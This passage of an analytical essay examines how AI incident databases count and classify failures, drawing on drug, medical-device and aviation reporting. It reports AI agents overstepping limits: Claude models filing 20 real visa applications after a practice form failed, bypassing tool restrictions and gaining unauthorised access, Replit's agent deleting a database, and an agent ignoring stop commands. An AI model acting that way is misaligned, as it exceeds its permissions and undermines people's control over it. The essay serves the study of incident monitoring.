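A ratio of 1 would mean that the harm was no more prominent in reports on system A than in the rest. To see how far chance could have moved the result, analysts calculate a 95% interval. The standard formula, used for example in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of a muscle-damaging reaction, works on the logarithm of the ratio:

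exp(ln 3.86 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/100 + 1/900)) = about 2.4 to 6.2

The smallest counts matter most in this formula. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the ratio would still be 3.9, but the interval would run from about 0.9 to 17, so analysts could not rule out a ratio of 1.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a result, which is that the interval must lie entirely above 1 and be based on at least three reports. System A easily qualifies. The rule is lenient if analysts test many combinations. With 50 systems and 20 harms there are 1,000 pairs, and about 25 would pass by chance even if no system had a special link with any harm. The muscle-damage study therefore required more than 100 reports and a stricter statistical test.

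Duplicate reports can raise or lower the ratio. If ten of the 30 reports on system A were copies, removing them would cut the ratio to 2.6. If the copies were instead among the 100 reports on other systems, they would make the harm look more common in those systems than it is, which could hide a real problem with system A.

Even a correct ratio of 3.9 does not mean that system A is 3.9 times as dangerous. Suppose people had 50 million conversations with system A and 100 million with all the others. System A would then have the lower rate of reports of dangerous medical advice, at 0.6 per million conversations compared with 1 per million for the rest. Its ratio is high because it receives very few reports about anything else. If its developer fixed the faults behind half of the other 70 reports, system A would be safer, but its ratio would double to 7.7.

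Publicity can also raise the ratio by prompting people to report a harm they have just read about. The ratio can rise, too, if a product's users were already at higher risk of the harm. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of diabetes drugs and pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas for which diabetes is itself a risk factor. A companionship chatbot might similarly attract people who were already distressed. For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratio to compare the safety of different drugs.

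A high ratio is still a good reason to look more closely. For drugs, a clinician then reads the reports and judges whether they describe a plausible pattern, and Cutroneo and colleagues consider the narratives essential for this. An analyst with only the fields can find the suspicious combination but can't do much to explain it.

### Results from the Agent Incident Registry

AIR is a useful test of what counting AI incidents can achieve because it defines its unit of counting, merges duplicates and marks unknowns explicitly. Its headline figure is that 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted (81 of 336) involved realised harm.

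This figure depends heavily on how cases reached the public, so it does not show that a quarter of agent failures cause harm. Across the full registry, 202 records describe attacks seen in actual use or failures that occurred without an attacker, and 179 of them involved realised harm. The other 285 describe vulnerabilities that someone disclosed responsibly or that researchers demonstrated, and only five of those involved realised harm. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with realised harm would fall even if agents did just as much damage.

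A few prolific publishers also strongly affect the share of records with realised harm. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site the share rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40% (67 of 166). The share therefore depends heavily on whose publications the registry happened to include, and Kumar and colleagues do not offer 40% as a better estimate.

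The usual 95% interval, 20–29%, does not account for this problem because it treats each record as independent. When Kumar and colleagues instead resampled whole sources, keeping each publisher's records together, the interval widened to 15–38%.

When records are grouped by the autonomy field, realised harm appears in 8% of those on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. This difference does not necessarily mean that autonomy is dangerous, so the table separates the records by how the cases came to light, using counts from Kumar and colleagues.

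| Level of autonomy | Realised harm, all records | Attacks and failures in actual use | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the pattern disappears within each column. Nearly all the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. More than half of the records on fully autonomous agents come from actual use, where harm is common at every level. Autonomy is therefore confounded with the route to disclosure, meaning that the two vary together and analysts cannot separate their effects with these data. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every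 level had the same mix of routes, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These shares show no steady rise, although some of the groups behind them contain only one or two records.

This does not show that autonomy is harmless. So many records of autonomous agents may come from actual use because these agents cause more accidents there. If so, adjusting for the route to disclosure would remove part of autonomy's real effect. To find out, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind were running and what tasks they had.

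AIR's counts are more reliable for questions that do not involve rates, such as whether safety tests cover the kinds of failure that have already happened. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. AIR has 92 records of failures without an attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for, and 87 of them caused realised harm. InjecAgent does not test for failures of this kind, and that is true however many incidents AIR has missed.

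### The missing denominator

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs to know how many times something could have gone wrong, such as the number of miles driven, conversations held or tasks given to agents. An incident database cannot provide this number, since nobody reports the tasks that went well. Adding a field for the product's number of users would not solve this, because the database would still have no figures for products without incidents.

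Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. The count can therefore double if usage doubles, if systems become twice as dangerous, or if journalists become twice as likely to report harm.

Self-driving cars show how much the denominator can matter. US law requires certain companies to report crashes on a standard form, so the counts are much better than those for most AI harms. The regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

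Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage from an industry association's figures and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, rather than from the crash forms. To scale Waymo's mileage up to the whole industry, they averaged two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. The 68% figure is actually Waymo's share of crash reports, which approximates its share of mileage only if Waymo crashes about as often per mile as its rivals. Using 68% alone would give roughly 137 million miles in 2025 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, so the rate would still fall.

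For deliberate misuse, the denominator is even harder to find. Fraudsters do not publish the number of deepfake scams they attempt, and many people who see through one never report it. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether the success rate of deepfake investment scams was rising or falling, so they labelled the trend "unclassifiable".

### Counting from the AIID and AIM

Mengesha and colleagues still use public databases, but with several cautions. AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story that appears weeks later may become a second entry for the same event. AIM also includes composite stories, which discuss a pattern of harm across many cases rather than one incident. The AIID sometimes has the opposite problem, with a single entry covering a whole cluster of incidents.

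The AIID also depends on a small group of people. At the time of the analysis, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of them started following a new subject, the database could show a trend that mainly reflected what they were reading.

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate these problems by asking how many conversations with US users in 2024 and 2025 involved a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. A search of AIM found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which reduced the increase from almost tenfold to threefold, based on only four cases.

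In the AIID, the matching entries rose from two to 12. The team had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each entry, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Six of the 12 entries described individual people, and three described safety tests.

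Mengesha and colleagues made a separate estimate from usage figures and data published by OpenAI. It suggests that conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with an inadequate response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with an inadequate response would then have fallen from 60% to about 33%. This relies on the large assumption that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the team put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%.

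Mengesha and colleagues argue that databases still provide a useful minimum count despite the double counting. So many AI harms go unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably records fewer than occurred. This is convincing for self-harm, where AIM has only 77 entries compared with an estimate in the millions. It is less convincing for a rare and heavily publicised harm, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, because reporters may miss few cases and write about each one for months. Mengesha and colleagues also call the databases a "hard lower bound", which is too strong unless someone has first removed the duplicates and checked the estimates for composite entries.

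A minimum is also weak evidence of whether harm is increasing, because the proportion of cases it misses can change. Mengesha and colleagues respond that comparing two periods cancels out any bias that stays constant. But bias is difficult to keep constant in practice, and AIM changed its method in November 2024, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 doesn't meet that condition.

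## What is lost when an unforeseen failure must fit the fields

Every count in an incident database depends on someone putting each event under a suitable heading. A new kind of failure may have no suitable heading because the form's designers did not know it could happen. A reporter or coder still has to enter something, and the entry can hide what was new about the event.

### Twenty visa applications

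Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took during testing and internal work. It groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool.

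The sensitive forms included applications for US visas. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications this way. One was in May and 19 were in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

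Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes the information about visas to a State Department spokesman.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair on the known facts. A database that ranked events by harm would put them near the bottom. Yet Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the White House responded to the disclosures by requiring AI companies to report incidents.

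A coder could classify the case under three existing schemes. The harm framework from CSET, the Georgetown centre, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's causal taxonomy, as described in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, has fields for the entity responsible (human or AI), the intent (intentional or unintentional) and the timing (before or after deployment), and each field also allows "other". The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has the most detailed fields for agents. AIR closed its dataset a month before Anthropic's disclosure, so the entries below are one plausible coding and do not come from the databases.

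| Scheme and field | Likely entry | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: harm | No tangible harm | A government department received 20 applications that no applicant had made |
| CSET: sector of deployment | Government, or none | The model was on test at an AI company |
| MIT: entity | AI | People set up the practice form that failed |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional, or other | Whether the model registered that the second form was real |
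| MIT: timing | Pre-deployment | The test reached a live website |
| AIR: disclosure route | Safety failure | The failure happened during a test |
| AIR: causal role | Agent acted | What the agent's instructions were |
| AIR: realised harm | No | The filings continued for months |
| AIR: autonomy | Semi-autonomous | The agent had permission only to practise |
| AIR: attack surface | Browser agent | There was no attack |
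| AIR: trigger | Autonomous action without an adversary | The practice form failed to load |
| AIR: guardrail | Unknown | The practice form was itself supposed to keep the agent away from the real one |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. "No" seems right for realised harm, since the department processed nothing. But Kumar and colleagues list one research demonstration that AIR counts as realised harm because code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and a coder could argue by analogy that the State Department was affected too. For timing, a coder might reasonably prefer "other", because "pre-deployment" usually suggests that a fault came to light before it could affect outsiders.

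Even if coders agreed on every entry, they would have nowhere to record the most informative fact, that the model replaced a broken practice form with the real one. In AIR's fields, the case would look much like Replit's deletion of a customer's database, because in both a semi-autonomous agent acted without an attacker. To prevent a repeat, a developer would need to know that Replit's agent ran destructive commands during a freeze, while the other agent looked for a substitute when its test page failed.

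### Forced fits and "other"

The visa case has an entry under "attack surface" even though nobody attacked anything. This is a mild example of a forced fit, in which a coder picks the nearest available answer although it does not really apply. The entry looks as definite as any other, so an analyst who has only the field can't tell that the coder hesitated.

Forced fits are hard to detect even in a carefully built database. Kumar and colleagues also labelled AIR's records with the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a list of ten kinds of security risk in AI agents, and found at least one code for all 451 records within the list's scope. Perhaps the ten codes cover nearly everything that goes wrong with software agents, or perhaps some were applied to failures they don't really describe. For 175 of the records, the codes came only from rules written by Kumar and colleagues, who caution that full coverage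 is not independent validation.

The visa applications could go under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which is for agents that use a legitimate tool unsafely within their permissions, or under "Rogue Agents". Each code fits only partly, but AIR lets a coder assign both, and 350 of its records have more than one code. The totals for the ten codes therefore overlap, so analysts can't add them up to get the number of records.

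When no listed answer comes close, the coder can use a residual category such as "other". AIR sorts incidents by how they began into seven named families and "other", which holds 113 of its 487 records (23%). AIR also keeps the original descriptions, so a researcher could read all 113 and look for an eighth family. In a database that kept only the code, the researcher could learn only that none of the seven families applied to those incidents.

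The classic work on residual categories is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which examines, among other systems, the international classification of diseases that doctors use to record causes of death. Bowker and Star see a use for headings such as "not elsewhere classified". If a doctor has to give a precise cause on thin evidence, the statistics look more certain than they are, whereas a residual code makes the uncertainty visible. But a hurried doctor can also use the code to save time. An analyst who sees many deaths under "other" therefore can't tell how many were hard to classify and how many were coded in haste.

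Residual categories can also grow because the technology has changed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A residual category that large is a clear sign that the taxonomy is out of date, but the "other" code alone doesn't show what the new categories should be.

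### Missing facts and uncertain boundaries

A reporter can fill in a form completely and correctly and still have nowhere to put the decisive fact, even one as ordinary as a date. Hoefer describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. They criticised a delay of roughly two months. A form with a single field for the date of the incident would contain only "July", so nobody could work out the delay from it.

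The missing fields here are easy to name, because investigators in many industries already distinguish the date of an event from the dates of its detection and notification. The visa case is harder, because few designers would have thought to include a field for "what the agent did when its practice environment failed" before hearing of such a case.

Someone also has to decide where an event begins and ends. The 20 visa applications could be one record, because they seem to share a cause. They could also be two, for May and August, or 20, one for each filing. If there were one record and no field for the number of repetitions, readers would not learn that the model filed 19 more applications about three months after the first, which suggests that nobody had yet noticed the first. If there were 20 records, a chart would show a surge in August but not that the same faulty set-up caused all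 the filings.

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a record in the OECD's automated monitor, AIM, merges earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The summary attributes them all to misconfigured test environments, so a single record makes sense to a reader interested in that cause. But an analyst counting affected organisations would have to take the number from the text. Someone asking whether the first breach could have served as a warning would need three dates, and the summary gives only a range, from April to July 2026.

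### Causes built into the form

A form can also influence what an investigator looks for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel made this argument in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual rested on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. Investigators tend to find causes that reflect these assumptions, and the organisation then treats those causes as the problems to fix.

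The study examined manuals, so it does not measure how many causes investigators missed by following them. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same accident to teams with different manuals and compare the results. Still, the mechanism is easy to see in the visa case.

An investigator using a form designed for software faults would probably record that the practice page failed to load and recommend repairing it. With a form designed for cyberattacks, the investigator would look for a compromised system and, if the State Department is right, find none. If the form had a field for "what separated the test from live systems", the investigator might conclude that nothing adequately separated them. This last finding is the closest to what Anthropic acted on, since EconoTimes reports that the company switched off some live web capabilities during tests and added oversight.

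US agencies have since defined a category that fits better. Hoefer describes federal guidance from October 2026 on "control incidents", in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep people in control. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, which seems right if the instructions limited the model to the practice form.

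The new category also builds in an assumption about causes, however. Actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This separates two problems, but some events will combine them. If an agent followed a hidden instruction to open one file and went on to delete a hundred, an investigator would have to decide which cause was primary. Anyone who later counted only control incidents might miss the case.

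### Twelve reports under four codes

Reports of the same new failure may end up under different headings, so that no heading's total changes enough for anyone to notice. This is a greater risk than a single misfiled report, which does little damage.

In a hypothetical database, four codes ("software fault", "unauthorised access", "user error" and "false information") each normally receive 50 reports a quarter. Then 12 reports arrive about agents that mistook a live system for a practice one. No code fits, so coders spread the reports evenly across the four, and each code's count rises from 50 to 53.

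If reports arrive independently, a quarterly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. The square root of 50 is about 7, so a rise of 3 is well within normal variation. Adding up the four codes does not help much, because their total rises from 200 to 212 and a total of 200 typically varies by about 14.

The result depends a great deal on where the 12 reports go:

| Where the reports go | Usual count | New count | Typical chance variation |
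|---|---|---|---|
| Four codes, three reports each | 50 each | 53 each | 7 |
| A little-used "other" | 30 | 42 | 5.5 |
| A heavily used "other" | 100 | 112 | 10 |
| A code of their own | 0 | 12 | Close to 0 |

The reports would be easy to notice under their own code, but nobody would have created that code before learning of the failure. The more realistic choice is between spreading the reports across existing codes and putting them under "other". If "other" normally receives 30 reports, 12 more is about twice the typical variation and might prompt someone to read them. If it normally receives 100, 12 more would barely stand out. An operator who hopes to spot new failures by watching "other" therefore needs to keep it small.

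Scattering mainly causes delay. If an analyst investigates any code that rises by more than twice its typical variation, each of the four codes would need at least 15 extra reports, so 60 people would have to report the new failure before any code triggered an investigation. The number could be higher in practice because reports often come in bursts, for example after a news story, which makes ordinary counts more variable than the square-root rule implies.

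### Medical devices that use AI

Medical device reports provide the best measurements of how well fixed fields capture AI failures. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that each report has fixed fields, including an event type, along with a written description and the manufacturer's comments. Researchers can therefore compare the fields with the text.

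In 2024 Handley, Krevat and colleagues looked for safety problems with AI in 429 FDA reports on devices that use it (*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, npj Digital Medicine). They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI, and had too little information to tell for another 148 (34.5%). The reports included free-text accounts, but these had not supplied the missing facts either.

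A year later, a larger study by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to AI devices and checked how often four fields were blank or contained "No information".

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
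| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the counts in the same passage come to 65%, but even 65% is well above the figure for devices in general. Babic and colleagues consider these gaps especially serious for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with different patients or users. Without the location, nobody can check whether the errors come from particular places.

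The difference between the two columns may largely reflect the habits of two manufacturers rather than AI. Two products, a system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). DarioHealth, which makes the glucose monitor, explained in its reports that some users had refused to help with troubleshooting or had not replied to repeated messages.

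The event types also fitted badly. Babic and colleagues describe three: malfunction, injury and death. Only two of the 943 reports had the type "death", both for the glucose monitor, and neither narrative attributed the death to the device. In one, the user's husband reported her death but said that she had many health problems, and there was no indication that the device was involved. An analyst relying on the event type would have counted two deaths linked to AI devices, a link the narratives do not support.

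One report classified as an "injury" concerned HeartFlow, a system that analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company's investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and colleagues therefore regard "injury" as inaccurate. This is debatable, because the reporting rules they cite list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event. The entry may correctly describe what happened to the patient, but the event type covers only the outcome, and someone analysing the reports could easily take it as evidence about the cause.

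"Malfunction" covered 91% of the reports and a wide range of events. One glucose monitor user had used an expired cartridge of test strips, and another report concluded that the user had misused the device. Two reports on a system for monitoring patients remotely described emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill someone. All of these events have the same event type, so a total for "malfunction" combines a user's mistake with a failure that could be fatal.

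Babic and colleagues write that a "significant proportion" of the reports have inadequate event types, without giving a number. Their examples show that the codes and narratives sometimes conflict, but not how often, except for the two deaths.

The event types also have no category for less direct effects. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. Neither "injury" nor "death" suits a near miss, so a reporter would probably choose "malfunction" even if the device had worked as designed.

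Some failures can't be reported at all, because the form treats a failure as a single event that hurt, or could have hurt, a particular person. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% has nothing to report, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. The same problem arises when a model becomes less accurate because its patients have changed, or when it makes more errors for one ethnic group than another.

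Regulators' forms often don't even record whether a device uses AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) draws on two reviews of devices in the European Union, Australia and the United States, and a survey of 20 regulatory databases worldwide. Most of the databases had no label for AI, mainly because the standard vocabularies for naming devices had no terms for it. The reviewers had to screen reports by hand to find adverse events involving AI. They also tried language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

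The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, although Ong and colleagues found its criteria unclear and doubted that some of the devices belonged there. The list identifies products, which can still fail because of a cracked screen or a flat battery. The codes for device problems do not isolate AI failures either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses an international set of codes with 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software problems in both ordinary programs and AI systems. Reports of a frozen menu and a missed tumour could therefore share a top-level code.

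The software can also change between reports. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received a software update. If a report gives only the product's name, an engineer may not know which version failed or whether an update has fixed the problem.

### Facts that a required field can prompt

People writing freely also leave things out, sometimes because they don't know a fact is relevant. The glucose monitor user with the expired test strips happened to mention them. Another user might describe the wrong reading at length without thinking to check the packet, and a required field for the expiry date would prompt them to look.

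AIR's compulsory fields rely on the same idea. If coders did not have to make an entry about safeguards for every record, they might never notice that an article about a rogue agent mentioned none.

But a required field can collect only what the person filling it in knows or can find out. AIR's coders work from public sources, so many of their answers are "unknown". Anthropic could explain much better what separated its practice from the live internet, because it had transcripts of what the model did. It published a narrative account and deliberately gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. A regulator with a required field on this point might have learned more from one line than the public did from the whole account.

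The person answering also needs records. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance on control incidents calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root causes. Without these records, a developer may have to guess when an agent left its test environment, and if the form does not accept "unknown", the guess will look like any other answer. In MAUDE, by contrast, reporters can leave the field for the event's location blank, and none of the 943 reports on AI devices contained a location.

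Required fields can even reveal problems that nobody would have written about because there was no single event to describe. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on any significant update to an AI device's training data and any substantial change in how or where people use it. They also want manufacturers to compare results for similar patients and assess performance across demographic groups. A hospital's account of one patient would probably include none of this. Babic and colleagues partly acknowledge the proposal's limits. "Substantial" is vague, and a manufacturer can't report a change in patients that it hasn't noticed.

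Prompts of this kind work best from the second case onwards. When an agent first mistook a live form for an acceptable substitute, someone had to describe what happened without being prompted. A designer can now add the question "Was the agent supposed to be working in a test environment?" The next developer to have such an incident would then have to answer it, and an analyst could find both cases with one search.

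## What free narratives preserve and where they fail

A drone operator was flying about 120 feet above the treetops when two alerts warned of aircraft approaching at the same altitude. The operator turned the drone around and saw a Black Hawk helicopter at 500 feet, then a second aircraft coming in fast. Because of the terrain, the drone would have had to climb to about 300 feet to reach the landing spot, so the operator took it down as close to the trees as possible. The operator could also have crashed it on purpose, but that could have started a forest fire near people's homes.

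The operator sent this account to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and Feldman, Bastami and Holbrook quote it in *What Would You Have Done?* as an example of a report that others can learn from. A form could easily record the altitude, airspace and aircraft types, but it would probably miss the order of events, the terrain and the operator's reasons. An official who saw only "near miss, drone and helicopter" might advise operators to land at once, which in this case meant climbing towards the other aircraft.

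Narratives can also preserve details that nobody thinks important at the time. This depends on who writes them, what that person can see, and whether anyone keeps the text.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, as NASA explains in *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes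 to the agency that could punish them.

Reporters to the ASRS fill in some fields as well as writing an account. The general form shown in a NASA presentation (2021) has tick-boxes for weather, light and class of airspace, among other things. The ASRS is therefore a model for using narratives alongside fields, but it provides little evidence of how narratives would perform alone.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can alert the organisation responsible. They also match reports of the same event, so a pilot's and a controller's accounts can form one record.

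The analysts then choose some reports for full analysis. An analyst codes each of these with the system's taxonomy and may phone the reporter to clear up a point, adding the answer to the record. This call has to happen before the analyst removes the reporter's name and contact details. After that, a researcher with a new question has only the text to work from.

William Reynard, a former director of the ASRS, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts keep the narrative and add a synopsis, comments and codes. Some codes cover factors that made the event possible, and others cover "recovery", meaning whatever stopped the incident from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the result.

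Analysts may question the reporter, but they are not allowed to contact anyone else to confirm or refute the story. An ASRS record is therefore a set of claims by the people involved, with an expert's interpretation. Reynard considers such records a good way to learn why people acted as they did. More than 70% of the reports he describes involved human error, and most reporters admitted their own mistakes frankly. But NASA acknowledges that reports reflect their writers' biases and fears, and that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

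The organisations that receive alerts can check them. After one alert in 2023, the FAA confirmed that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After another alert, about ramp procedures, the airport found that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. Someone with access to more than the report had to determine that the first problem called for a corrected chart and the second for work with the controllers.

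Reynard also gives the best argument for keeping narratives. His staff thought many reports were trivial until later reports showed that the earlier ones pointed to a serious underlying problem. The staff concluded that they could not tell in advance which reports were trivial.

Yet the modern ASRS does not appear to keep every narrative. It keeps a short set of fields for all reports, including the month, time of day, location, aircraft model, type of event and type of reporter (NASA, 2017). Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes the data kept from every report as "excluding the narrative". Only reports that analysts select for further work enter the public database, and NASA destroys the originals. If Reynard is right about trivial reports, some of the discarded narratives would have become useful later. Researchers can still count those reports, but they cannot reread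 them to find what the analysts overlooked.

The ASRS has had practical effects, according to NASA's anniversary newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The newsletter lists more than 8,150 alerts and credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for crews at critical stages of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

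### Old news stories and a new question

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository began before AI agents were common, and neither has a field for how independently a system was acting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) nevertheless uses both to study how things go wrong between people and agents, and how these failures change as agents do more by themselves.

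The researchers searched a June 2026 copy of the databases, which held 3,754 records, for incidents involving any of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, which they checked against the linked news reports. They excluded 255, most often because the system was not an agent, and kept 695.

Two of the researchers wrote a short description of what had broken down in each of 200 of these incidents. The team grouped the descriptions and revised the groups more than 16 times, ending with 12 failure modes. An incident can have several modes. One is "limited visibility", in which users cannot tell what the agent is doing. Another is "no timely intervention", in which the problem is visible but nobody has a real chance to stop it.

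To test the categories, the two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes, which is good for judgements based on news stories.

An AIAAIC entry from 2017 shows how old accounts can be useful. An Amazon Alexa in Germany started playing loud music in the middle of the night while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the noise ended only when neighbours called the police, who entered his home and unplugged the device. In 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's emails and carried on despite her repeated commands to stop. She could not stop it from her phone either, and it deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer. The journalists who covered the Alexa story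 were not studying AI agents, but they reported that the man could not stop the device from his phone, so Wang and colleagues could use the story as an example of a user without adequate control.

The researchers also coded each incident as low or high autonomy, depending on whether a person was involved at each step. High-autonomy incidents made up 54 of the 60 with no timely intervention, but only five of the 54 in which users became unhealthily dependent on a system. Wang and colleagues do not treat these figures as rates, because the figures describe only what the public record contains. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so comparing them with low-autonomy incidents is partly a comparison of newer and older products.

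Agents differ in which actions need approval and whether they run in the background, but the news stories covered these points too inconsistently to code. An agent whose user approves its plan in advance therefore has the same autonomy code as one whose user sees only a summary afterwards.

Wang and colleagues list several facts that the two databases do not record, including how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. They also list who bore the outcome, although the AIID does name the harmed parties. A narrative can include all of these facts, but only if a journalist asks about them.

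### How complete are the 12 categories?

Wang and colleagues tested whether their search had missed any kind of failure by reviewing a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing failure modes. They concluded that the taxonomy was "saturated", meaning that further cases would probably not add a category.

This is useful evidence, but 23 incidents is a small test. The sample suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of those in the databases. If one in twenty of the missed incidents belonged to an unknown thirteenth mode, the chance that none of them would appear among the 23 is 0.95^23, or about 31%. The test therefore makes a common missing category unlikely, but it could easily miss a rare one, the kind a safety researcher may most want to find.

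The test also cannot detect failures that neither database contains. Wang and colleagues expect the public record to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and to leave out failures that companies catch internally. Even for public stories, the two databases overlap only partly. Of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six were in both.

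### Accounts by engineers

Engineers can describe parts of a failure that users and journalists never see. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incident reports on systems that combine several components, such as a search tool and a language model. Of these, 97 came from the public issue trackers and post-mortems (a team's written accounts of what failed and why) of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 were anonymised company reports from 2024 and 2025.

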